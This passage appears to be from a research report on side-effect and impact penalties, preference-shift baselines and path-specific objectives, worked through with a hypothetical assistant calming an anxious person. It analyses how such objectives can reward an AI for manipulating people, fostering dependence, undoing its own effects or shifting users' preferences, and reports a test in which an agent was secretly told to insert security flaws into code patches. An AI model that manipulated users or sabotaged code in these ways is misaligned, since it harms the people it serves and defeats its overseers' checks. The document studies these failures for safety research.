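The stepwise baseline compares the agent's action with what would happen if the agent stopped now, and stopping can be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would spill in the crash too. An assistant in the middle of a crisis conversation may be in a similar position. If it fell silent, the person might lose all trust in it. In that case, an assistant that destroyed the person's trust by lying to them would incur no penalty for the lost trust, because silence would have destroyed it too.

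Lindner and colleagues describe a different problem in environments that are very sensitive to small disturbances. Even an ordinary action there leads to a very different future from doing nothing, so the agent incurs a large penalty for almost everything it does. If the designer lowers β enough for the agent to act, the penalty may also become too small to prevent serious harm. Lindner and colleagues have chaotic physical systems such as the weather in mind, but conversations seem to be similarly sensitive, since nearly any reply changes what follows compared with silence.

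One response is to choose a better default than silence. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the car could follow the road by default, but note that this policy is hard to define without reference to the task. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner proposed training a "dumber" policy and using it as the default at each step, so that the baseline reflects what normally happens. For an assistant, that default could be a plain, sympathetic reply. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a related idea from Kosoy (2021), who uses the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human as a reference value. This value is a standard for performance, not impact, but a designer could borrow it and measure the assistant against what a counsellor would have done. The penalty would then depend on a judgement about good care, and impact penalties were meant to avoid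 such judgements. In their later paper, Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of default to the designer.

### Effects that run through people's reactions

When the task is to change a person, almost everything the assistant achieves depends on how the person responds. Krakovna and Turner debated how a penalty should treat such responses while Turner was working on an early form of the stepwise comparison. Turner argued against penalizing the agent for how people chose to react, because that would give it a reason to stop them from acting at all. In one version of his proposal, people in the do-nothing forecast therefore behaved as though they had seen the agent act, so their reactions appeared on both sides of the comparison and cancelled out.

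Krakovna objected that this gives the agent an incentive to manipulate people, because it can avoid the penalty for an effect by getting a person to cause it. Suppose the assistant can access the person's calendar and could reduce their anxiety by cancelling a visit from a critical sister. If it cancels the visit itself, it incurs a penalty for the change. If it convinces the person that the sister means them harm, and the person cancels the visit, the assistant incurs no penalty for the cancellation.

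In Krakovna's view, the stepwise comparison avoids offsetting but leaves the incentive to manipulate, while the inaction baseline discourages manipulation but can lead to offsetting. Her example of offsetting is an agent that deflects an asteroid. Under the inaction baseline, the asteroid would have killed the people it threatened, so everything they do afterwards counts as impact, and the agent could lower its measured impact by stopping them.

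Turner agreed that an agent able to manipulate people could escape the penalty. He also doubted that any rule free of value judgements could distinguish an agent that forces someone to break a vase from one whose action leads them to decide to break it. He and Krakovna disagreed about what would happen if the penalty did count people's reactions. Turner expected the agent to hold people in stasis. Krakovna was less sure, because that is itself a large effect, and she thought such a penalty might instead discourage undue influence.

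Rollouts that include people's reactions reduce the problem, since the assistant would then incur the penalty for the cancelled visit when it spoke. But this works only as far as the rollouts can predict those reactions. Krakovna pointed out that an agent could still favour effects that are too hard to model, as the long-run consequences of a remark often are.

Neither treatment of reactions suits the anxiety case, because the calm is itself a reaction to what the assistant says. If reactions cancel out, the assistant gets no penalty for calming the person, even with a lie. If reactions count in full, honest reassurance and a lie get the same penalty whenever they lead to the same score.

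### Restarting the comparison less often

Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward, which lies between restarting at every step and never restarting. This protects the calm in the anxiety case, but it penalizes correcting the dependence. The reward arrives at step 1, when the assistant has already scheduled the messages. In the new baseline the assistant does nothing further, so the messages continue and dependence rises to 4. Leaving the messages running earns 45. Tapering them creates a gap of 4 from the baseline at each of 15 steps, so it earns 45 − 60 = −15. The penalty for correcting the dependence is therefore 60, compared with 4 under the stepwise baseline with rollouts. The rollout that Vika adds at each restart would subtract the predicted dependence from both totals and leave their order unchanged.

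The Alignment Newsletter's summary of Vika's post at first described this design as using the last rewarded state as the baseline. Vika corrected the summary, because that would be a form of starting-state baseline. In the dependence example, the two versions give opposite results. If the baseline is fixed at the person's condition at step 1, baseline dependence stays at 0, so tapering earns 45 and failing to taper earns −15. But the assistant would also lose reward if bad news later distressed the person, so it would gain by keeping the news from them.

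Naiff and Goel consider a limited time window, in which the agent plans its next τ steps and compares the result with doing nothing for the same τ steps. They think this could be a reasonable compromise, because it limits offsetting to recent changes. They acknowledge that the agent can still offset within the window and that it isn't penalized for effects that arrive after the window ends.

Both weaknesses appear in the anxiety case if one window follows another and the event reward is 50. An assistant that calms the person at step 1 gains 5(τ − 1) by making them anxious again at step 2, because it then avoids the penalty for the rest of the window. If τ is greater than 5, an assistant that keeps the person calm gains 4(τ − 5) by tapering the messages.

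| Length of window | Gain from undoing the calm | Gain from tapering |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 10 steps | 45 | 20 |
| 20 steps (the whole episode) | 95 | 60 |

A window long enough to detect the dependence also gives the assistant a larger reward for undoing the calm. A state reward of 6 removes the gain from undoing the calm, as it does under the inaction baseline.

### Time-inconsistency

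Armstrong's second objection, made in the comments on Vika's post, is that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent. An agent is time-inconsistent if its present preferences conflict with its later ones, which can give it a reason to restrict its future choices. In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button and incurs a penalty whenever a move changes its ability to reach a red button. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, and a long detour reduces the penalty. But the robot can do better than either if it can first block itself from moving south, the direction in which the red button lies. While the block lasts, the robot cannot reach the red button from anywhere, so walking past it makes little difference to that ability. The robot takes one small penalty for giving up a move it didn't need, since it never meant to press the red button, and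 avoids larger penalties on the short route.

Armstrong's comment mentions only the stepwise baseline, but his argument also applies to the inaction and starting-state baselines. The robot gains under those too by making sure it cannot reach the red button quickly. The objection therefore gives a designer no reason to prefer any of the three.

The problem comes from measuring impact by what the agent is able to do. In the anxiety case, the penalty depends only on the person's condition, so the assistant would gain nothing by restricting itself. It might gain something if the penalty were based on attainable utility. Calming someone changes how easily the assistant could frighten them, and the assistant could avoid part of the resulting penalty by first having the person block alarming messages from it, even though it never intended to send any.

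### Recent uses of the penalties

Researchers still use the stepwise comparison, though seldom for language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* notes that work on side effects in such agents has mostly consisted of evaluation. One of the tests it lists, ToolEmu, replaces an agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them, so researchers can observe risky actions without the consequences. Other systems check an agent's actions from outside as it runs, for example by blocking tool calls that would be hard to reverse.

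*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies a penalty of this kind to language-model agents. Several weaker models score each action the agent might take, and the penalty adds up how far those scores differ from their scores for a baseline action. In a coding test, the baseline was the patch from the agent's briefest attempt at the problem. In text-based games, which had no option to do nothing, it was the available action with the fewest ethical violations. Both baselines resemble Turner's idea of a simpler default policy, but the method assumes the baseline action is safe. In the coding test, the researchers secretly told the agent to insert a security flaw into about half of its most thorough patches. Without the penalty, 55.0% of the selected patches contained a flaw. With the penalty and a target of 5%, 5.0% did, but the share of problems solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%.

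*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* describes experiments that are closer to helping someone. In four of its gridworlds, a human is trapped in a vat, and the agent can free them only by smashing it. With the task reward and a stepwise side-effect penalty, the agent rescued the human in at most 0.3% of episodes. Adding an empathy term raised this to at least 99.5%. The term estimates how much better or worse off the agent would be in the human's place after its action than after doing nothing.

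The empathy term also uses a stepwise comparison, but it rewards improvements, whereas the absolute gap in the anxiety case penalizes them. The empathy term relies on the agent's own experience, since the agent could fall into a vat during training and learn what being trapped prevents. An assistant has no comparable experience from which to estimate what calm is worth to an anxious person. The trapped human is only a motionless cell in a grid. Turner and colleagues and Krakovna and colleagues also tested in gridworlds, and the tests on language-model agents used code and text games. None of these tests measured how a penalized agent affected a real person.

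## Comparing with how the person would have changed anyway

People get over frights, tire of hobbies and revise their opinions without any help from an AI. Some researchers therefore propose to measure an AI's effect on a person against a baseline, the course that the person's preferences and feelings would have taken without it. This is cautious, because if nobody can say which changes in a person are good, an AI that keeps people close to the baseline will probably do them little harm. That suits a video recommender, which shouldn't be changing people, but an assistant whose task is to change someone can succeed only by moving them away from the baseline.

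### Why the reference should move with the person

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea for recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or posts a user sees. A recommender that plans ahead to maximise clicks can get more of them by making its users easier to please. Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts" in preferences that they more or less trust, and treat any large departure from those as suspect, without trying to define a harmful change. They say that choosing the safe shifts corresponds to choosing a baseline in the research on side effects.

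Their simplest safe shift is no shift, which keeps the user's initial preferences as the reference. They call this very crude, because people routinely change and nobody wants a system that tries to prevent that. Their second candidate is how the user's preferences would have changed without the system's interference, which they call natural preference shifts.

Suppose the person in the anxiety case would recover unaided, with the score falling by a quarter of a point per step until it reaches 3 at step 20. The assistant still earns 50 when the score first reaches 3, and β is still 1. The starting-state baseline would penalize this recovery, just as it penalized the rise in anxiety after the worrying phone call. If the baseline is instead how the person would have changed anyway, there is no penalty for the recovery, and the assistant earns the full 50 without intervening.

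But this baseline also discourages a faster recovery. If the assistant calms the person at step 1 and keeps them calm, the gap starts at 4.75 and shrinks to 0, the penalties add up to 47.5, and the total is 2.5. The assistant does best by waiting, which leaves the person more anxious than they need to be for 19 steps. If it calms them early, it can raise its total to 45.25 by returning them to their old course at step 2. If the score would have stayed at 8, the person's own course is the inaction baseline applied to one person, and it rewards undoing the calm in the same way.

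### Influence as any departure

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the idea a formal language. The usual model of sequential choice has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving between states, and one fixed reward function. Their dynamic-reward decision process (DR-MDP) lets the reward function change. It consists of

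M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the outside world, and A is the set of the agent's actions. Θ is the set of the person's cognitive states. Each cognitive state θ includes everything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the evaluation that a person in state θ would give to one step of events. The transition function T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) gives the joint probability of the next world state and cognitive state, so the agent's action can alter both.

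In their main example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he then rates each further exposure at 100. An agent that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it plans over three or more steps. A second example uses the same numbers. An AI trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, to exercise. She resents the nudge while she is tired and welcomes it once she has energy. Most people would object to what happens to Bob, and many would approve of what happens to Diana, but no formula that uses only the numbers can distinguish the two cases. This is the strongest reason for a baseline that doesn't require judging which changes are good.

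To say that an AI influenced someone, Carroll and colleagues argue, one has to say relative to what. They use the evaluations that the person would have had if the agent had done nothing at every step. A policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, influences the person if

P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop)

where H is the number of steps and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person in this sense.

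The definition is broad in three ways that matter for an assistant. It covers slight changes as well as large ones. It covers accidents, so an agent that acts at random influences a person if its actions happen to alter their evaluations. It also compares the whole course of a person's change, not just the end point. Calming someone and then restoring their anxiety still counts as influence, because the person was calm when they would otherwise have been anxious. An agent therefore gains nothing by offsetting its effect under a rule built on this definition, whereas a penalty that accrues step by step rewards offsetting.

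### The simulated recommender

Carroll and colleagues tested their 2022 proposal on simulated users. At each step the recommender shows a user a selection of content, and the user picks one item. If uₜ stands for the user's preferences and xₜ for the chosen item, both written as lists of numbers, the user's engagement is the product uₜᵀxₜ, which is high when the item matches the preferences. The departure from a safe course is

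D = Σₜ E[xₜᵀuₜ − xₜᵀuₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

The departure from natural preferences is the engagement the user got from the chosen items, minus what the same items would have been worth to the person the user would have become on the safe course. The recommender maximises engagement, minus ν₁ times the departure from initial preferences, minus ν₂ times the departure from natural ones. This is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of each item's value to the user now, to the user at the start, and to the user who would have developed without the recommender. The experiment weighted the three values equally by setting both ν₁ and ν₂ to one third.

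To estimate the natural course, the researchers let users interact with a recommender that shows a random selection. This only approximates having no recommender, because users are still shown a feed. Ideally, the researchers would have observed users who could see all the content and choose freely from it, but nobody can collect that data.

The simulated preferences are directions on a circle, and each user starts near 130°. The researchers adapted the rules of change from a theory in economics. Users expect future feeds to look like the current one, and they drift towards preferences that they expect to be more convenient with such feeds. At each step they give a weight of 0.9 to what their present preferences favour and 0.1 to what the new ones would favour. The researchers also made users choose less randomly when their preferences are around 80° and, more strongly, around 270°. Predictable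 users engage more, so a recommender can increase engagement by moving users to either region. With random content, users drifted mostly towards one of the two regions. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement pushed them to the other, and one that optimised only for the next step did the same to a lesser degree.

In the first set of tests the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the researchers scored them with the users' true preferences. They call this oracle training, because no real company could see those preferences. The results are totals per user, averaged over 1,000 runs:

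| Recommender | Engagement | Score under initial preferences | Score under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but the items it got users to choose scored below zero under both their initial preferences and their natural preferences, meaning those they would have developed anyway. The penalty raised the first score from −0.08 to 6.21 and the second from −1.09 to 4.57. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30%, which is larger than the slight loss Carroll and colleagues describe. This left engagement below what the short-sighted recommender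 achieved without a penalty.

The penalized recommender also served users' initial preferences better than their current ones (6.21 against 5.28). By the formula above, its departure from initial preferences was negative. With videos this is odd but harmless. But if an assistant were rewarded in the same way for satisfying the preferences an anxious person had when they first asked for help, it would have a reason to keep serving those preferences after the anxiety had gone.

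In practice, a company would have to use records of what it showed people and what they chose to learn how preferences change. The researchers therefore built a dataset of 10,000 trajectories, each 10 steps long. They used 7,500 to train a neural network that infers a user's preferences and predicts how they will change, and the other 2,500 to check it. Recommenders trained on this learned model had true combined scores of 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The learned model's estimates of those scores were 7.17 and 15.15. Its estimate for the manipulative recommender, the one trained without the penalty, was more than twice the true score, but it still ranked the two correctly.

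### What assumed users can show

The simulation shows that the method can work if preferences change roughly as the researchers assumed. The result with the learned model is the most useful, since it suggests that a company could detect a harmful recommender before releasing it, without observing preferences directly. That result still depends on knowing how users choose items based on their preferences, a rule the researchers gave the network. Its predictions held up fairly well when the rule was moderately wrong, but larger errors made them worse.

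The rise in the combined score is weaker evidence, because the penalized recommenders were trained to maximise that score, so a high value mainly shows that the training succeeded. The researchers defined the natural course as safe, and nothing in the simulation makes 80° a better place for a user to end up than 270°.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning's incentive to manipulate users would lead to manipulation, so the results don't measure how often real recommenders manipulate people. They also expect real people to change in more complicated ways, for instance because their beliefs about the world change as well as their beliefs about the next feed. The largest gap for this report is that none of the simulated users had asked to be changed, so the experiment tests whether a penalty can prevent an unwanted side effect on a person,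 but not whether it would obstruct an intended effect.

### Two objectives built on the do-nothing course

The 2024 paper compares eight possible objectives for an agent that can influence people, two of which rely on the do-nothing course. The natural-shifts objective judges what happens by the evaluations that the person would have had if the agent had done nothing:

maximise E[Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

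The natural-shifts objective keeps the natural-preference term of the 2022 method, drops the other two terms, and uses a wider notion of what can change in a person. An example about a therapy chatbot shows its advantage over judging by initial evaluations. Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using the chatbot. A chatbot that serves his initial evaluations will encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them anyway. Under the natural-shifts objective, his doubts count from the moment he would have reached them on his own.

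The constrained objective is stricter. The agent maximises the person's evaluations as they actually are at each step, but it may use only policies that leave the course of those evaluations exactly as it would have been:

maximise E[Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)], subject to P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop)

This constraint rules out any task whose purpose is to change those evaluations. Let G be the set of courses that count as success, for example those in which the person is calm by step 5. Since every course must have the same probability under π as under π_noop, so must G, and P(G | π) = P(G | π_noop). An assistant that obeys the constraint therefore succeeds as often as no assistant would. If one person in five would be calm by step 5 anyway, one in five will be calm with the assistant, and in the original anxiety case nobody will. No reward changes this, because the agent compares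 rewards only among policies that satisfy the constraint.

A designer might try to get around the constraint by counting anxiety as part of the outside world rather than part of θ. The definition allows this, because Carroll and colleagues don't fix what belongs in a cognitive state. They think, for example, that not wanting breakfast just after eating one probably shouldn't count as a change in what a person values. But a calmer person usually evaluates things differently. They want to accept invitations they would have refused, and the constraint forbids that change even if anxiety itself is left out of θ. A tutor who hopes to make a pupil like mathematics can't use this workaround, because the goal is to change what the pupil likes.

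The natural-shifts objective allows the calming if the anxious person would have approved. Suppose that the person, left alone, would stay at 8 and would rate each calm step at 6 and each anxious step at 0. Keeping them calm for 20 steps then scores 120, while undoing the calm after one step scores 6. If they instead believe that worry keeps them safe and rate each calm step at −2, the assistant does best by leaving them anxious. The table compares these results with the penalty from the earlier sections.

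| Rule | Calm the person and keep them calm | Calm them, then restore the anxiety by step 2 | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for distance from the do-nothing course, event reward of 50 | −50 | 45 | 0 |
| Natural-shifts objective, anxious person wants calm | 120 | 6 | 0 |
| Natural-shifts objective, anxious person distrusts calm | −40 | −2 | 0 |
| Constrained objective | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

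The natural-shifts objective doesn't stop the agent from changing people. The probabilities in its formula come from the do-nothing policy and the agent can't alter them, so unlike the ordinary recommender, the agent gains nothing by making the person easier to please. But it can still gain by changing the person if the change leads to events that the unchanged person would have rated highly.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but isn't pursuing it, and his AI assistant could push him to. If he became a poet, he would hate the life and rate each step of it at −10. Left alone, he would have kept the ambition, so the objective counts every step of his life as a poet as a success, and the agent keeps him at it. In another of their examples, the objective also favours clickbait. Clickbait disappoints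 users and makes them rate later recommendations lower, but the agent goes by the ratings of a user who has never been disappointed.

The anxious person can end up in Derek's position. Suppose the person is invited out at each step, and the anxious self would have rated going at −3 and staying at home at 1. The person is now calm and wants to go, but the assistant earns more by talking them out of it, because its reward still depends on the anxious self's ratings. Now suppose that the calm person can't be talked out of going and that the anxious self would have rated being calm at only 2 per step. Each calm step then earns 2 − 3 = −1 and each anxious step earns 1, so the assistant gains by making the person anxious again, which is offsetting even though the formula contains no penalty for impact.

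Across their examples, Carroll and colleagues find that the constrained objective mostly leads the agent to do nothing. They note that under both objectives, the agent forgoes helping a person become better than they would have become on their own.

### The reply that the method is for other systems

A defender of the 2022 method can answer that it was meant for recommenders, not for supervising therapy. A recommender's job is to find things people like, so any lasting change in their preferences is a side effect, and the do-nothing course is a sensible reference for measuring it. Carroll and colleagues also said at the outset that their list of safe shifts was incomplete and that the method would penalize some harmless systems. They propose treating a large departure as a reason to investigate before release. Even when they train against departures, they use a weighted sum rather than a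 ban, which they describe as hedging between several imperfect ideas of what is good for the user.

The reply is sound but implies a limit, which the 2024 paper largely accepts. That paper, which shares three authors with the earlier one, names educational assistants and therapy chatbots as systems that may be built mainly to influence people for the better. For such systems, it proposes a further objective that takes into account all of the person's possible evaluations.

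Flagging departures from the do-nothing course is much less informative when an assistant is meant to change people. If the assistant calms 90 of 100 people who would otherwise have stayed anxious, it produces at least 90 flags, and a reviewer would still have to find out which people it had helped to see their situation clearly and which it had lied to. Flagging only changes outside the task, such as a shift in a patient's political opinions, would help more, but someone would then have to decide what the task includes.

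### Limits in place of penalties

Two papers from 2026 extend this idea. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) treats both earlier papers as models of a single user, and studies whole populations whose values shift with their surroundings and with one another. This complicates the baseline, because a person's friends may be using assistants too, and their altered views are then part of how that person would have changed without an assistant of their own.

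*Constructive Alignment* (2026) keeps the comparison but limits the difference instead of aiming for closeness. Its principle of bounded influence restricts how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences within a given period, relative to how those preferences would have developed under a reference policy. The paper accepts that preference change is natural and is concerned with large or rapid shifts driven mainly by the system, especially those that leave the person worse off. It adds that the right reference policy depends on the person's culture and stage of development.

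A limit works better than a penalty in the anxiety case, if the agent loses nothing while it stays within the limit. Suppose the assistant may move the score at most 5 points from the do-nothing course, and at most 1 point per step. It can bring the person from 8 to 3 in five steps, and it earns the same 50 whether or not the calm lasts, so it has no reason to undo the calm. With a limit of 4 points, it can't complete the task. But the designer has to know in advance how much change the person needs, and that can shift while the assistant is working. For example, if bad news would have raised the do-nothing score to 10, a limit of 5 requires the assistant to let a calm person's score rise from 3 to 5.

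The limit also applies regardless of the direction of the change. *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing preferences using standard measures of the distance between two probability distributions, which give the size of a shift but don't show whether it was an improvement. A limit that lets the assistant calm someone by 5 points would therefore also let it frighten them by 2 points.

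## Naming in advance which changes are intended

On one view, no limit or baseline can separate an intended effect from a side effect, because an effect is intended when somebody asked for it, and comparing two states of the world can't show what somebody asked for. Somebody therefore has to say which changes the task calls for before the assistant starts. A short list may be enough, but lists work badly when one change in a person brings another with it.

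### Lists and questions

The designer can keep the inaction baseline and penalize only changes that are not on a list of permitted ones. In the anxiety case, the list has one entry, a fall in the anxiety score from 8 to 3. With an event reward of 50, the assistant now earns 50 for calming the person and keeping them calm, because the five-point gap is no longer penalized. It would earn the same 50 if it restored the anxiety, so it gains nothing by doing so. Any positive state reward would make lasting calm the better course, whereas without the list that reward had to exceed 5 per step.

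The list also gives the right result for the reassuring messages that make the person dependent. Dependence is not on the list, so an assistant that leaves the messages running loses 4 units of reward at each of 15 steps and finishes with −10, while one that tapers them at step 5 keeps its 50. Because the entry specifies a direction of change, the assistant still loses reward if it frightens the person.

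Naming the intended changes in advance causes problems when the designer doesn't think of them all. In the earlier example, better sleep and time with friends added 3 to the measured gap after ten calm steps. If neither is on the list, the assistant is penalized 30 for them over the last ten steps. It finishes with 20 if it lets the person go on improving and with 50 if it brings the anxiety back after step 10. The designer could instead permit whatever follows from the calm itself, which would cover sleep and friends. But that would also cover a calm person's decision to stop taking their heart medicine because they no longer worry about their heart.

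A designer who lists the intended changes still needs a baseline to keep the assistant from interfering with unlisted changes that it didn't cause.

A designer who can't complete the list can have the assistant ask a supervisor which features may change and treat every other feature as locked. The assistant needs few questions if it asks only about features that a good plan would alter. Suppose teaching a breathing exercise would change the person's morning routine, while sending messages would change their trust in the assistant and their dependence on it. If the supervisor permits the change in routine, the assistant can teach the exercise without asking about trust or dependence. However, permission to change trust doesn't specify how far it may rise or whether the assistant may raise it by flattery. The supervisor may also be the anxious person, whose answers the assistant can influence.

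A list of features also leaves out what the assistant uses each change for. A person may come to trust an assistant because it has been honest with them. Another assistant may build the same amount of trust to keep the person talking. Most people would want to treat these cases differently.

### What an agent is after

Some researchers capture this difference with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of a decision problem with arrows from causes to effects. Some nodes stand for the agent's decisions, some for its utility (the quantity it tries to maximise), and the rest for other features of the world. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the test results that the lecturer cares about. Student illness also affects attendance,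 but the decision does not affect illness.

The lecturer has a control incentive on attendance, because the lecturer can affect it and has something to gain from doing so. Formally, there is a control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, some situation pa that can arise and some alternative decision d satisfy

E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

Here U is the agent's utility, and U_{X_d} is the utility it would get if X alone responded as though the agent had chosen d. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain the idea by imagining two copies of the agent's decision, one that affects the world only through X and another that affects it in every other way. If the copy that works through X affects utility, the agent has a reason to control X. This can happen only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility.

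An effect that lies on no such path is a side effect. In an example about a fitness tracker, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) classes dirty gym clothes as a side effect of physical activity. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds the impact incentive, which covers an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence helps the agent or is only a side effect. An impact penalty also doesn't distinguish influence that helps the agent from side effects.

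Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a closely related definition of intention. As *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) restates it, an agent intends to influence X if it wouldn't mind choosing a different policy once its effect on X was guaranteed anyway. The agent intends a particular outcome only if it intends to influence X and the outcome is both possible under its policy and optimal for the agent. The paper finds several problems with this account of particular outcomes and replaces it, but keeps the intuition behind it.

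To see how the test works, suppose the designer in the anxiety case instead gives the assistant a reward of 6 for every step at which the person is calm and still talking to it. The assistant can teach a breathing exercise or send reassuring messages, and either brings the score to 3 at step 1. A person who learns the exercise leaves after step 10, for a total reward of 60, while one who comes to depend on the messages stays for all 20 steps, for a total of 120. The assistant therefore sends the messages.

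If the person were going to become dependent anyway, both methods would earn 120 and the assistant would be willing to switch to the exercise. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, it therefore intends to influence the person's dependence. If the designer instead rewarded calm whether or not the person was still talking, dependence would not increase the assistant's reward. If it still chose the messages, perhaps because they worked faster, the same dependence would be a side effect.

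These definitions concern what the agent aims for, which may differ from what the person asked for. In this example, the person wanted calm, but the assistant aims for both calm and dependence.

### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove an agent's incentive to use some part of the world as a means to its goal, while it otherwise pursues its task as usual. The paper calls a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Its example is a person's political beliefs, since there may be no ethical ranking of such beliefs. Dependence seems delicate too. Some reliance on help is healthy, so it is hard to say how much is right, and an assistant that tries to increase it could do real damage.

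The method begins with the causal graph. In the modified anxiety case there are two paths from the assistant to its reward:

- action → calm → reward
- action → dependence → longer conversation → reward

The designer marks dependence as protected and leaves calm unmarked. For the purpose of scoring actions, the designer then deletes every arrow that carries the assistant's influence into dependence, whether the arrow comes straight from the action or from some unprotected feature that the action has changed. This leaves the value of dependence open. The designer fills it in with a natural distribution, an estimate of how dependence would have developed if the assistant had taken some default action. The agent then scores each action a by

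U(π, a, Z_ā)

This is the total reward if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy π afterwards, while the protected features Z take the values they would have had under the default action ā. The real person may still become dependent, but reward from that dependence no longer counts towards the score.

If dependence would have stayed at 0 under the default action, the assistant scores the messages as though the person would leave after step 10:

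| Course of action | Actual dependence | Ordinary total | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach the breathing exercise | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Send the reassuring messages | 4 | 120 | 60 |
| Calm the person, then restore the anxiety by step 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant no longer gains by making the person dependent. It doesn't gain by undoing the calm either, because the objective contains no penalty for impact that this would reduce.

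The natural distribution is itself a kind of baseline, so the designer still has to choose one. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this. The most principled is to simulate how the protected features would develop under a policy the designer trusts. A designer who can't do that can use a rule for how the features usually develop, such as dependence fading by one point per step. The simplest option is to hold the features at their present value, which works if they are unlikely to change much. In every case, the estimate must not depend on the action the agent is scoring, or the incentive would return.

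A mistake in this estimate does less harm than a mistake in the baseline of an impact penalty. The assistant will misjudge how much reward its actions will bring, and may plan badly as a result. But it has no reason to push the person towards the mistaken value, because it isn't rewarded for doing so.

Ward, Everitt and colleagues write in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that "impact measures try not to influence, while path-specific objectives don't try to influence." A recommender with an impact penalty on its users' preferences has a reason to stop them from developing new interests, but one with a path-specific objective does not.

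### Not trying is sometimes not enough

Farquhar and colleagues ran two tests of the method. In one, an agent had to reach an ice-cream before it melted. The long path gave a reward of 1 and the short path gave 10, but a person was standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushed the person and got 10. The researchers then protected the person's position by scoring every action as if the person stayed on the path. Pushing now gained the agent nothing, so it took the long path.

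They also made the agent act at random one time in ten. Sometimes it knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short way, since the person was no longer on it. Its average reward rose to 1.43. On a corrected score that subtracts 11 for barging, it still averaged 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent.

Farquhar and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage, but with a person it could leave harm uncorrected. Suppose the person has already become dependent by accident, and the designer holds dependence at its present value. The assistant will then plan for someone who stays dependent. It neither gains nor loses by tapering the messages, whereas it lost 4 under the stepwise baseline with rollouts.

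The other test used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked on an article became more loyal to the service, and all users became more interested in whatever topics they were shown. The researchers protected preferences but not loyalty, because they assumed a service may earn loyalty by being good. They averaged the results over 100 runs. All three ways of choosing the natural distribution slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, and the simulated policy did slightly better than the others. As the researchers intended, none of them noticeably changed how fast loyalty drifted.

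But preferences kept drifting. Even a recommender that chose articles at random shifted them somewhat, and accurate recommenders shifted them faster because they kept showing people the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the protected feature is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. They also say that stability is hard to prove and that it was an unstated assumption of earlier methods of the same kind.

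Dependence is probably not stable in this sense. Suppose the breathing exercise takes one step longer to work than the messages. Its path-specific total falls from 60 to 54, while the messages still score 60. The assistant sends the messages because they work faster, and the person becomes dependent even though the assistant had no incentive to cause dependence.

The designer could add a penalty on dependence to make up for this. Ward and colleagues, who illustrate the same problem with echo chambers, warn that combining path-specific objectives with impact measures would bring back some of the bad incentives. In the anxiety case, whether this happens depends on which feature the designer penalizes. If the designer penalizes changes in time spent with friends, relative to what the anxious person would have done without the assistant, the assistant will lose reward when the person starts going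 out again.

### When one change brings another

The method works best when the assistant can produce calm without dependence. Here it can do so by using the breathing exercise instead of the messages, and the designer can remove its reason to produce both effects. If the two methods are equally quick, even a slight preference for the exercise will lead the assistant to choose it.

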